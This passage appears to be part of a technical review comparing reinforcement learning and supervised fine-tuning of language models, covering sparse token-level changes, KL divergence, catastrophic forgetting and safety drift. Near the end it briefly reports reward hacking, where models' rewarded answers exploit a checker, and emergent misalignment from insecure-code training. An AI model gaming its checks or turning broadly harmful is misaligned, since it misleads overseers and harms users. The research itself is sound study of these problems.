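AIME 2025 provides a cleaner test because the competition took place after the Qwen2.5-Math models came out. Training on the sail problem raised accuracy from 4.6% to 7.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 6.7% to 10.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The test has only 30 questions, so each gain is about one more question solved.

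## Which tokens change after training

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues at Alibaba compared models before and after training, token by token. Most next-token predictions had barely changed. But replacing a dozen to a few hundred tokens per answer with the other model's tokens was enough to give the original model the whole gain in accuracy, or to remove it from the trained model.

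### Comparing predictions on the same text

The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it. One was the DAPO model, which had no KL penalty, and the other came from SimpleRL, an open project that used GRPO with tighter constraints. The researchers sampled 32 answers per AIME 2024 problem from each trained model. At every position in those answers, they computed the next-token distributions of the trained model and the original one. Both models had the same preceding text, so a difference at one position was not caused by earlier differences.

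The difference was measured with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Swapping the distributions doesn't change its value, which never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The patterns were similar for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. The DAPO result shows that most predictions can stay almost the same without a KL penalty. The gap between 83% and 98% is harder to interpret because the two runs also differed in training data and clipping, and the DAPO model had improved about twice as much.

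The percentages depend partly on how Meng and colleagues truncated the distributions. At each position, they kept only the most probable tokens that together reached 70%, as they did when sampling. If a token's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.95, it is the only token left in both truncated distributions, so the measured divergence is zero even though the full distributions would differ by at least 0.04 nats. Truncation can also exaggerate a change, since a rise from 0.69 to 0.71 removes every other token from one distribution but not from the other. However, Meng and colleagues found the same sparsity when they used estimates of the full distributions.

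On average, the changes were largest near the start of an answer, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end. The researchers link the early changes to choosing an approach, and the late ones to formatting the final answer and stopping. Individual answers also had occasional large changes throughout.

Even where the JS divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's most probable token was usually already likely under the original model. It was among the original model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. The DAPO model's top token had an original probability below 1% in only about 5% of these cases. This is expected from on-policy sampling.

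A version of Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned with SFT showed larger changes at many more positions. Its training made five passes over 42,000 examples from a DeepSeek-R1 dataset, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training method with that of the data.

### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the few changed predictions caused the gain, Meng and colleagues generated answers with both models together:

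1. Give both models the prompt and the text so far, and compute the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold, sample the next token from the trained model. Otherwise, sample it from the original model.
3. Add the token to the text, and repeat until the answer ends.

For the Qwen2.5-32B models, the thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 nats. The researchers also stopped swapping after a set number of tokens and let the original model finish alone, which showed how accuracy depended on the number of swaps. In a reverse experiment, the trained model wrote most of the answer and the original model supplied the tokens at high-divergence positions.

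The table shows how many swaps it took to roughly match the other model's accuracy. The counts exclude swaps where both models had sampled the same token.

| Test and trained model | Tokens from the trained model | Accuracy | Tokens from the original model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
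| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. The main model continues from text that includes the swapped tokens, so one swap can change everything after it. The percentages give the share of tokens that the other model chose, not the share of the answer that changed.

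The models' closeness did not guarantee the recovery. The researchers prove that, with a threshold of ε on the KL divergence, the mixed policy's sequence-level divergence from the trained model is at most ε times the average number of unswapped tokens. With ε = 0.03 and 950 unswapped tokens, the bound is 28 nats, far too large to ensure similar accuracy.

### Random tokens and opening words

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan et al., 2026) compared four pairs of Qwen models on MATH500, each pair an original model and a version trained with GRPO or PPO. The two models in a pair differed in their most probable token at about 1% to 4% of positions. Substituting the trained model's token at each of these positions reproduced its accuracy exactly. Akgül et al. treat this as evidence that these tokens cause the gain, but both models always took their most probable token, so correcting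 every disagreement necessarily recreates the trained model's answer. Their control is more informative, since substituting random tokens from the original model's top 20 gave no improvement.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoided this problem by sampling from the original model wherever it and the trained model agreed on the most probable token. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and used the checkpoint from step 460. On 120 AIME problems, taking the trained model's preferred token at about 4% of positions raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

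All of these mixed answers began with "Alright". Forcing the original model to start with that word, and changing nothing else, raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. Also using the original model's own most probable token wherever the two models later disagreed raised it to only 14.7%. Reducing randomness at those positions was therefore not enough, and the trained model's particular choices mattered. Those choices are hard to imitate with a simple rule. The trained model often wrote "Wait", but inserting that word after certain formulas lowered the original model's accuracy to 4.5%.

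The opening of the answer may matter even more in shorter runs. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with GRPO for 300 steps on the MATH training problems. The KL divergence peaked at the first two tokens of the answer and was small afterwards. The probability of starting with a full stop followed by two line breaks and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo, and that of starting with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen.

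Supplying these openings to the untrained models gave about the same MATH500 accuracy as 100 steps of training for Olmo and 50 for Qwen. A short run can therefore get much of its gain by changing how the response opens, after which the model continues almost as it would have before training.

### The direction of the change

The size of a divergence does not show which tokens became more likely. In a companion paper, Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, used the signed difference

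Δ = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

for a sampled token y, where π is the trained model and π_ref the original one. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) This is the log-ratio used in the k1 estimator, but here the token comes from the original model. If Δ is below a negative threshold, training has made the token clearly less likely, and a fresh sample from the trained model replaces it.

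The researchers tested three pairs of models with 14 or 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024. Replacing 5% to 11% of tokens in this way brought the original models within a point of the trained ones. Choosing positions by KL divergence took clearly more replacements, and choosing them by entropy took more still.

A small example shows why the sign helps. Suppose the original model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A rule based on divergence replaces the token every time, even when the original model samples A. The signed difference in log probability is +0.59 for A and −1.61 for B, so a rule based on it replaces the token only when the original model samples B, which is half the time.

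Part of this advantage comes from counting replacements that leave the token unchanged. When the divergence rule replaces A, the new token is usually A again. If we count only replacements that change the token, the divergence rule makes 0.50 per position and the signed rule makes 0.45. The signed rule also overshoots, giving A a probability of 0.95 when the trained model gives it 0.90.

### Why gradients favour uncertain positions

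Huang and colleagues explain the sparsity through the gradient. A language model produces a score called a logit for each token, then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to get probabilities. When the policy samples token y, the derivative of log π(y) is 1 − π(y) for y's own logit and −π(j) for the logit of any other token j. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to

(1 − π(y)) + Σ π(j) = 2(1 − π(y))

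where the sum covers all tokens other than y. Leaving aside clipping and the KL term, the update pushes on the logits with this strength times the size of the advantage. For a token with a probability of 0.99 the factor is 0.02, and for one with a probability of 0.10 it is 1.8, or 90 times as much.

Unlikely tokens are also sampled less often, which offsets some of this difference. Averaged over the tokens the policy would sample, the factor is 0.04 at a position where two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 1.0 where both have a probability of 0.5. Training therefore has little direct effect on positions where the model is almost certain, with or without a KL penalty. These positions can still change indirectly because all positions share the same weights.

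In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but excluded the least likely tokens from sampling. Removing even the bottom 5% of the probability mass lowered accuracy substantially. This shows that unlikely tokens matter, but their large gradients may not be the reason, because filtering also left the policy with fewer alternatives to try.

Giving unlikely tokens more weight in training raised the average score on three benchmarks from 42.1% to 43.8%, but a method that favours likely tokens also raised it, to 43.1%. Repeated DAPO runs with the same model varied by about 1.4 points in *Sparse but Critical*, so these gains are too small to confirm the explanation.

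### What an average KL divergence can hide

Suppose that ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and that the other 990 have none. The per-token average is 10 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.005 nats, while the sequence-level total is 5 nats. A divergence of 0.5 nats is enough to turn an even choice between two tokens into a 95–5 one, so training can make ten such choices nearly certain while the average still looks negligible. In the two-outcome calculation, a total of 5 nats would allow the probability of a behaviour to rise from 0.7% to 100%.

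The same average could also come from 0.005 nats at every token, which would shift a 50–50 choice between two tokens only to 55–45. Neither the average nor the total distinguishes these cases. The average also depends on the length of the answers. If training doubles their length without adding more changed tokens, the average falls to 0.0025 nats.

In the Olmo run, for example, raising the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.68 nats. Answers with that opening averaged about 6,700 tokens, so this change adds only 0.0001 nats to the per-token average.

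A low average KL divergence is not evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. The sequence-level total and the divergence at the first few tokens are more useful to log, but only a test of the behaviour itself can show whether it changed.

### Mathematics problems and larger budgets

Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics. Meng and colleagues also found sparse changes on GPQA, and Huang and colleagues repeated their replacement test on 272 undergraduate science and engineering problems. Neither group tested whether swapping tokens could restore or remove a change in refusals. But Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that different fixed openings change how often the untrained Olmo model refuses, so a few tokens may matter for refusals too.

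The training budgets were also larger than those of many small runs. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B run in *Sparse but Critical* used a learning rate of 0.000001 and no KL penalty. Over 200 steps, it sampled about 1.6 million answers and made 3,200 gradient updates. The JS divergence grew throughout, fastest at the token positions that changed most.

The set of changed positions came to resemble the final set mainly near the end of training, partly because the last checkpoints are nearly the final model. Still, a run stopped after 20 steps would probably show fewer and smaller changes, and they might not be at the positions a longer run changes most.

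## RL's Razor: reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the same model on the same prompts with reinforcement learning and with SFT, a more even comparison than the token-level study of Qwen2.5-32B. They measured catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Reinforcement learning caused very little of it, although none of their language-model or robot runs had a KL penalty. They argue that a policy that learns from its own samples tends towards the solution closest to its starting point, and that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. Later studies support the first claim better than the second.

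### Frontiers instead of single runs

In the language-model experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics questions, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Each run made one pass over the prompts using the Dr. GRPO loss with β = 0, and sampled 64 responses for each prompt in a batch of eight. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept one correct solution per question. In a further experiment, OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, learned to pick up a can in simulation. Its reinforcement-learning runs used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than GRPO.

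A higher learning rate often improves performance on the new task but also causes more forgetting, so comparing one run of each method would be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted accuracy on the new task against performance on unrelated benchmarks. For the language models, the benchmarks covered common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. The published curves are fitted to the runs within two points of each method's frontier.

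As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed along the reinforcement-learning frontier but fell along the SFT frontier. The fall was sharpest for mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large loss. On the other two language tasks, models trained with SFT kept some of their earlier abilities at first but lost them quickly near their highest accuracy. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

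A smaller training budget for reinforcement learning can't easily explain the difference. Learning rates ran from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning, well above DeepSeekMath's 0.000001, and from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT. The frontiers also compare the methods at equal accuracy on the new task, so reinforcement learning had not learned less. However, the SFT frontier depends on who wrote the training solutions. DeepSeek-R1's long solutions are probably very unlike those of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the mathematics result may show SFT at close to its worst.

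### A toy task with many right answers

Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete runs to test what predicts forgetting, so they used a three-layer network. Its task was to take an image of a handwritten digit and output any digit of the same parity, so for a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They first trained the network jointly on this task and on recognising items of clothing, using 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

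Many output distributions solve this task perfectly, and SFT can teach any of them. One set of SFT labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity.

When the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL divergence on the digit task, the runs from all methods lay along one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL divergence gave an R² of 0.93, so the direction made little difference. Changes in weights and activations were much weaker predictors, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, forward KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71.

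Suppose that before fine-tuning the network gives each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.18 and each of the five wrong ones 0.02. Raising every correct label to 0.198 and lowering every wrong one to 0.002 gives 99% accuracy with a forward KL divergence of 0.14 nats. Putting 0.99 on label 0 and spreading the rest evenly gives about the same accuracy, but the divergence is 3.6 nats.

The most direct test used "oracle" SFT labels, sampled from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network's. This is the original network's distribution with the wrong labels removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. (The paper defines it by minimising the forward divergence, which is infinite here because the wrong labels get zero probability. Leaving those labels out of the sum gives the same distribution.) SFT on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement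 learning. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. At least in the toy task, the output distribution the network learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

### On-policy samples or negative examples

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT both in using fresh samples from the policy and in lowering the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task with four methods:

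| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Outside source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers an advantage of 0, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers sampled from the current policy. SimPO trains a model to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and here the wrong answers came from an external model.

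1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, reached a given accuracy with a clearly smaller KL divergence than SFT and SimPO. GRPO and SimPO differ in the form of their loss as well as in the source of the answers. SFT and 1–0 REINFORCE make a cleaner comparison because both only raise the probability of correct answers.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on other tasks. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown puzzle. The GRPO runs made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, with five responses per prompt and a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.05. Removing the penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

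Models trained with REINFORCE without an advantage estimate usually learned less than those trained with GRPO, but forgot little. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on instruction following lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 7.7 points with REINFORCE, 3.4 with GRPO and 27.8 with SFT. In one extreme case, SFT on Countdown puzzles reduced the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, from 41.6% to zero. After GRPO on the same puzzles, the win rate was 42.0%.

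### Why policy gradients stay close

The theoretical argument in *RL's Razor* treats a policy-gradient update with a 0-or-1 reward as two operations:

1. Filter out the current policy's wrong answers. This gives q, the always-correct distribution with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the policy.
2. Move the policy towards q by making answers drawn from q more probable.

The equivalence follows from rewriting the gradient of the success rate p:

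Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = p · Σ q(y) ∇log π(y)

Since r is zero for wrong answers, only correct answers contribute to the left-hand side, and each has q(y) = π(y)/p. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating the two operations leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse divergence from the starting model.

The result requires a finite set of possible answers and policies that form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. The family must also contain an always-correct policy. Each round must carry out the second operation exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. They also assume that every policy gives every answer a positive probability, which rules out an always-correct policy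 unless all answers are correct, so the result makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

Real training also breaks the condition on exact rounds, because it takes one small gradient step before sampling again. Suppose a policy has three answers, of which A and B are correct, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the third is wrong. The closest always-correct policy would keep A four times as likely as B. But if training adjusts the three logits directly, each step raises the logit of a correct answer in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the ratio of A to B grows. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, A is about 30 times as likely as B. The reverse divergence is then 0.76 nats, while the minimum for that success rate is 0.64.

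In this example, policy-gradient training ends near the closest solution but not at it. It also concentrates on the correct answers that were already most likely, which may be one reason entropy fell in the runs by Hatamizadeh and colleagues and in Skywork-OR1. The theorem concerns the reverse KL divergence, whereas the proposed law of forgetting uses the forward one, but this difference matters little for a short run.

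### A weaker correlation in other runs

Chen and colleagues tested how KL divergence relates to forgetting in their two smallest models, comparing GRPO with two kinds of SFT. "Self-SFT" used correct answers that the model had written before training, while ordinary SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the forward KL divergence on the new task, estimated from 100 examples, and the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points. The size of the divergences suggests that they are totals for whole responses.

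| Model and new task | Self-SFT: KL | Loss | SFT: KL | Loss | GRPO: KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
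| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in every row. Across the 18 runs, the linear correlation between divergence and loss was 0.52. Its square is 0.27, well below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although that figure came from a quadratic fit.

Much of the correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT. Without the GRPO runs, it falls to 0.37. In four of the six rows, the kind of SFT with the larger divergence forgot less than the other. The relationship also differs between tasks. GRPO on Countdown moved the Llama model by 70.6 nats with no loss, while the Qwen model lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU moved it by only 3.0 nats. Using the logarithm of the divergence for all 18 runs raises the correlation only to 0.62. A KL limit chosen for one task could therefore be badly wrong for another.

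The Self-SFT results are also hard to reconcile with the oracle experiment. For each prompt, the model's own correct answers are samples from its original distribution with the wrong answers removed, the same property that made oracle SFT successful in the toy task. Yet Self-SFT moved the Llama model 39.3 nats from its starting point on MMLU and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. One likely reason is that the model saw at most five answers per prompt, twice each, at a learning rate of 0.0001, so it could learn those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. The toy network was less prone to this error because it had only ten possible labels. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

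### Two explanations for the same result

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy data by picturing the model as a mixture of an old mode, which holds its earlier knowledge, and a new mode for the task. SFT and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty both minimise the divergence between the policy and a target, which is an ideal trained policy, not the reference model. They measure this divergence in opposite directions: SFT averages over the target's samples, and reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own.

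A simulation compared the two objectives using bell curves. When the policy was a single curve, the SFT objective reduced overlap with the old mode slightly less than the reinforcement-learning objective did, by 0.64 compared with 0.70. The result reversed when the policy had two curves. The SFT objective took probability from the old mode, reducing the overlap by 0.12, while the reinforcement-learning objective moved the new curve and left the old one largely intact. If the new curve had to move much further, the reinforcement-learning objective also began to cause forgetting.

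Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, formalised this picture as theorems. If the two modes don't overlap and w is the model's probability for the old one, SFT on new data alone minimises −ln(1 − w) plus a term for the fit within the new mode. The first term is 1.39 at w = 0.75 and reaches its minimum only when w is zero, however well the model represents the old behaviour. Their reinforcement-learning objective keeps the old mode, but its target already includes that mode, so part of the contrast with SFT comes from the choice of target rather than the direction of the divergence. Adding old examples to the SFT data also keeps the old mode. If they make up a fifth of the data, w settles at a fifth.

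The derivation by Chen and colleagues also needs a positive β, although they found that the penalty was usually unnecessary. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference distribution without its wrong answers. The argument by Shenfeld and colleagues ends at the same distribution, so the two explanations are closer than they first appear. Neither explains why training on one set of prompts damages the answers to others, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for this.

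### Disputes in 2026

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests understated forgetting because some used old datasets that the models might have seen before. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in turn, each with between 1,400 and 8,000 training examples.

| Method | Accuracy just after each task | Accuracy after all five | Unrelated benchmarks (59.5% before) |
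|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | — |

Training with GRPO lowered scores by 10.9 points on the trained tasks and 6.4 on unrelated benchmarks, but SFT lowered both by about twice as much. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning is not immune to forgetting, but supports the earlier finding that it causes less forgetting than SFT. Luo and colleagues say that *RL's Razor* attributes the reduced forgetting partly to GRPO's KL penalty, but that paper's GRPO runs on language models had no KL penalty.

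Luo and colleagues also object to measuring KL divergence on the new task. They use Pinsker's inequality to prove that the divergence on old-task prompts bounds the loss on those tasks. The divergence on new-task prompts gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar. They conclude that a KL penalty on the new task doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In the 4-billion-parameter runs, the penalty did reduce the loss from 10.9 points to 6.5, but they report no consistent benefit across model sizes.

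Evidence from outside reinforcement learning is also mixed. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from documents by fine-tuning and distillation. They calculated eight correlations between forgetting and KL divergence on the new documents, with values from −0.55 to +0.54. The three negative correlations all came from biomedical documents, which generally caused less forgetting, and each of the eight covered only a handful of runs. These results fail to confirm the law in a new setting, but they are not strong evidence against it.

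*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared runs with nearly equal drift, measured by something other than KL divergence. SFT retained 83% of earlier performance, while on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the student's own samples, retained 95%. A short reinforcement-learning run with similar drift lost only 0.2 points. In this small experiment, the source of the training text affected how much performance was retained even when drift was nearly equal. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the KL relation when deriving the extra forgetting that a poorly matched teacher causes.

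### Small runs without a penalty

On-policy sampling can keep a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty (β = 0), so a small KL divergence and stable scores on other tasks are not evidence that a penalty was working. But if the rewarded behaviour was rare at the start, the closest successful policy may be far from the starting point, and on-policy training does not stop the model from moving there once it finds enough successes.

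Protection against forgetting depends on fresh samples, but the model doesn't have to generate them at every step. Chen and colleagues also tested SFT on correct answers that the model generated at the start of each epoch. This matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, whereas Self-SFT, which reused answers from the original model throughout, caused heavy forgetting.

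This difference has little time to appear in a very short run. At the first update, REINFORCE with 1–0 rewards and SFT on the model's own correct answers have the same expected gradient if they weight the prompts equally, because the policy is still the reference model. The gradients diverge only as the policy changes. If a run of a few dozen steps changes the model little, its short length is a better explanation than its use of fresh samples. SFT on another model's answers, by contrast, can pull the policy towards unfamiliar text from the first step.

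Rounding can also make a small run look more restrained than it would if its gradients were applied exactly. Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding in the bfloat16 number format discarded many small weight updates. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 leaves the weight unchanged. Their runs in the more precise float32 format changed weights throughout the network but performed the same, so rounding did not limit learning in the bfloat16 runs. It might limit learning at a learning rate of 0.000001, unless the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

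## Safety behaviour after training on other tasks

A developer who trains a model on mathematics problems usually wants its other behaviour, including its refusal of harmful requests, to stay the same. The reward doesn't depend on refusals, and the training prompts rarely contain anything to refuse. Two studies found that reinforcement learning changed safety behaviour much less than SFT did. Neither study compared reinforcement-learning runs with and without a KL penalty, so explaining the difference requires other evidence.

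### The covariance between safety and success

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, start from the exponentially tilted policy. They sort the possible responses to a prompt into "token paths" and assume that each path r has a fixed success rate g(r) and a fixed safety rate s(r). Tilting gives each path the weight w(r) = exp(g(r)/β). The overall safety rate then changes by at most

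|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are over the reference model's paths. This is more than a bound. The new safety rate is E[s · w] / E[w], and subtracting E[s] leaves exactly Cov(s, w) / E[w], so the formula also gives the direction of the change.

Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 if the code passes its tests, and 10% of the reference model's answers contain a security hole. If 60% of the insecure answers and 40% of the secure ones pass, the overall pass rate is 42%. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes secure code 88.2% of the time, down from 90%. At β = 0.04, nearly every answer passes and the secure share is 0.36 / 0.42 = 85.7%. Lowering β further changes almost nothing, because the policy already consists of the reference model's passing answers.

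In this theory, if safety and success are independent, their covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same at any β, so a stronger penalty adds no protection. Cho and colleagues expect independence to hold when the reward is zero outside the target task. On a harmful request that never earns a reward, all paths have the same weight, so the optimal policy is the reference model.

However, if the training prompts contain no harmful requests, neither the reward nor the KL penalty acts directly on the model's answers to them. Those answers can still change because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. The theorem doesn't cover this effect because it optimises the distribution for each prompt separately.

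When independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the change in safety by √χ², where χ² is the average of (π*/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses and π* is the optimal policy. In the programming example, the bound is 49 percentage points at β = 1, although the actual change is 1.8. At β = 0.04 the bound is 118 points, which rules out nothing. With a 0-or-1 reward and a small β, the bound also rules out nothing for any task the reference model solves half the time or less. Subtracting the average safety rate before applying the same inequality would multiply the bound by the standard deviation of safety, here 0.3, and reduce the 118 points to 35.

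### Five sets of harmful requests

Cho and colleagues tested six Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and two after SFT on mathematics. They trained three of the six reinforcement-learning models themselves, with β = 0.0001 at 7 billion parameters and 0.001 at 32 billion. The tests used 1,418 prompts from five sets, which covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and two broader collections of harmful questions. One classifier scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and another judged whether the answer was harmful.

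On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The harmfulness score barely changed after reinforcement learning (−0.02) but rose by 0.83 after SFT.

The average for reinforcement learning does not show the increases in some models. Two of the six models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest set. Training lowered this to 53% in one and 38% in the other. On the same set, the rate rose in the other four models by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest increase was in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is nearly four standard errors on 1,000 prompts. Its results on the other four sets changed little.

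The claim that reinforcement learning preserves safety is therefore too strong, even for this study. The contrast with SFT is still clear. The two SFT models started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and reached 27.5% and 50.3% on BeaverTails. Other research groups trained them on different data, so the training method may not account for the whole gap. The ablations varied the algorithm, model size, task and generation settings, but not the KL penalty.

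### Alignment drift in fifteen kinds of behaviour

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT more evenly. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics (MATH) or programming (TACO), then measured fifteen kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the evidence) and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). The GRPO runs took 150 or 200 steps of 128 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt, a learning rate of 0.000005 and β = 0.005. SFT used the same amount of data but a learning rate two to four times as high.

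The average absolute change was 5.0 points after SFT and 1.5 after GRPO. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted after SFT and 3 after GRPO. All three GRPO shifts were in Llama-3.1-8B, which became harder to jailbreak and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more. Some of the 1.5 points is probably noise, since absolute changes don't cancel when averaged and a test with 250 questions has a standard error of about 3 points when the rate is near 50%.

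SFT improved 28 of the 60 results and worsened 30, with the largest changes in safety and controllability. Stopping early would not have prevented all of these changes. On Qwen2.5-3B, instruction following had already dropped by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint of the mathematics run, and it was down 11.8 points by the end.

Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models, measuring the divergence over the full next-token distribution on the training data. They compared 112 detailed results with the original models' results and counted a result as equivalent if it was statistically within 5 points.

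| KL coefficient in SFT | Average absolute change | Shifted | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 points | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift but also removed improvements from SFT, because a KL term acts on any departure from the reference model. A penalty therefore helps only if the reference model behaves better than the trained model would have. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also reports a penalty removing an improvement, in a small model of reward hacking where some rewarded answers exploit the checker. In one setting, training by itself lowered the share of these answers by about 10 points. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

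GRPO drifted less at β = 0.005 than SFT did at β = 0.5. The two coefficients are in different units, since GRPO's weighs the divergence against a standardised reward and SFT's weighs it against the log-probability of the training text. The drift figures also average over different sets of results. Still, the KL penalty is unlikely to explain GRPO's greater stability, because its coefficient was a hundred times smaller. On-policy sampling is a more likely explanation, as *RL's Razor* found that it limited drift without any KL penalty.

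### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when models trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to everyday questions. Emergent misalignment is a hard test for a KL penalty because the harm appears outside the narrow task on which the penalty acts.

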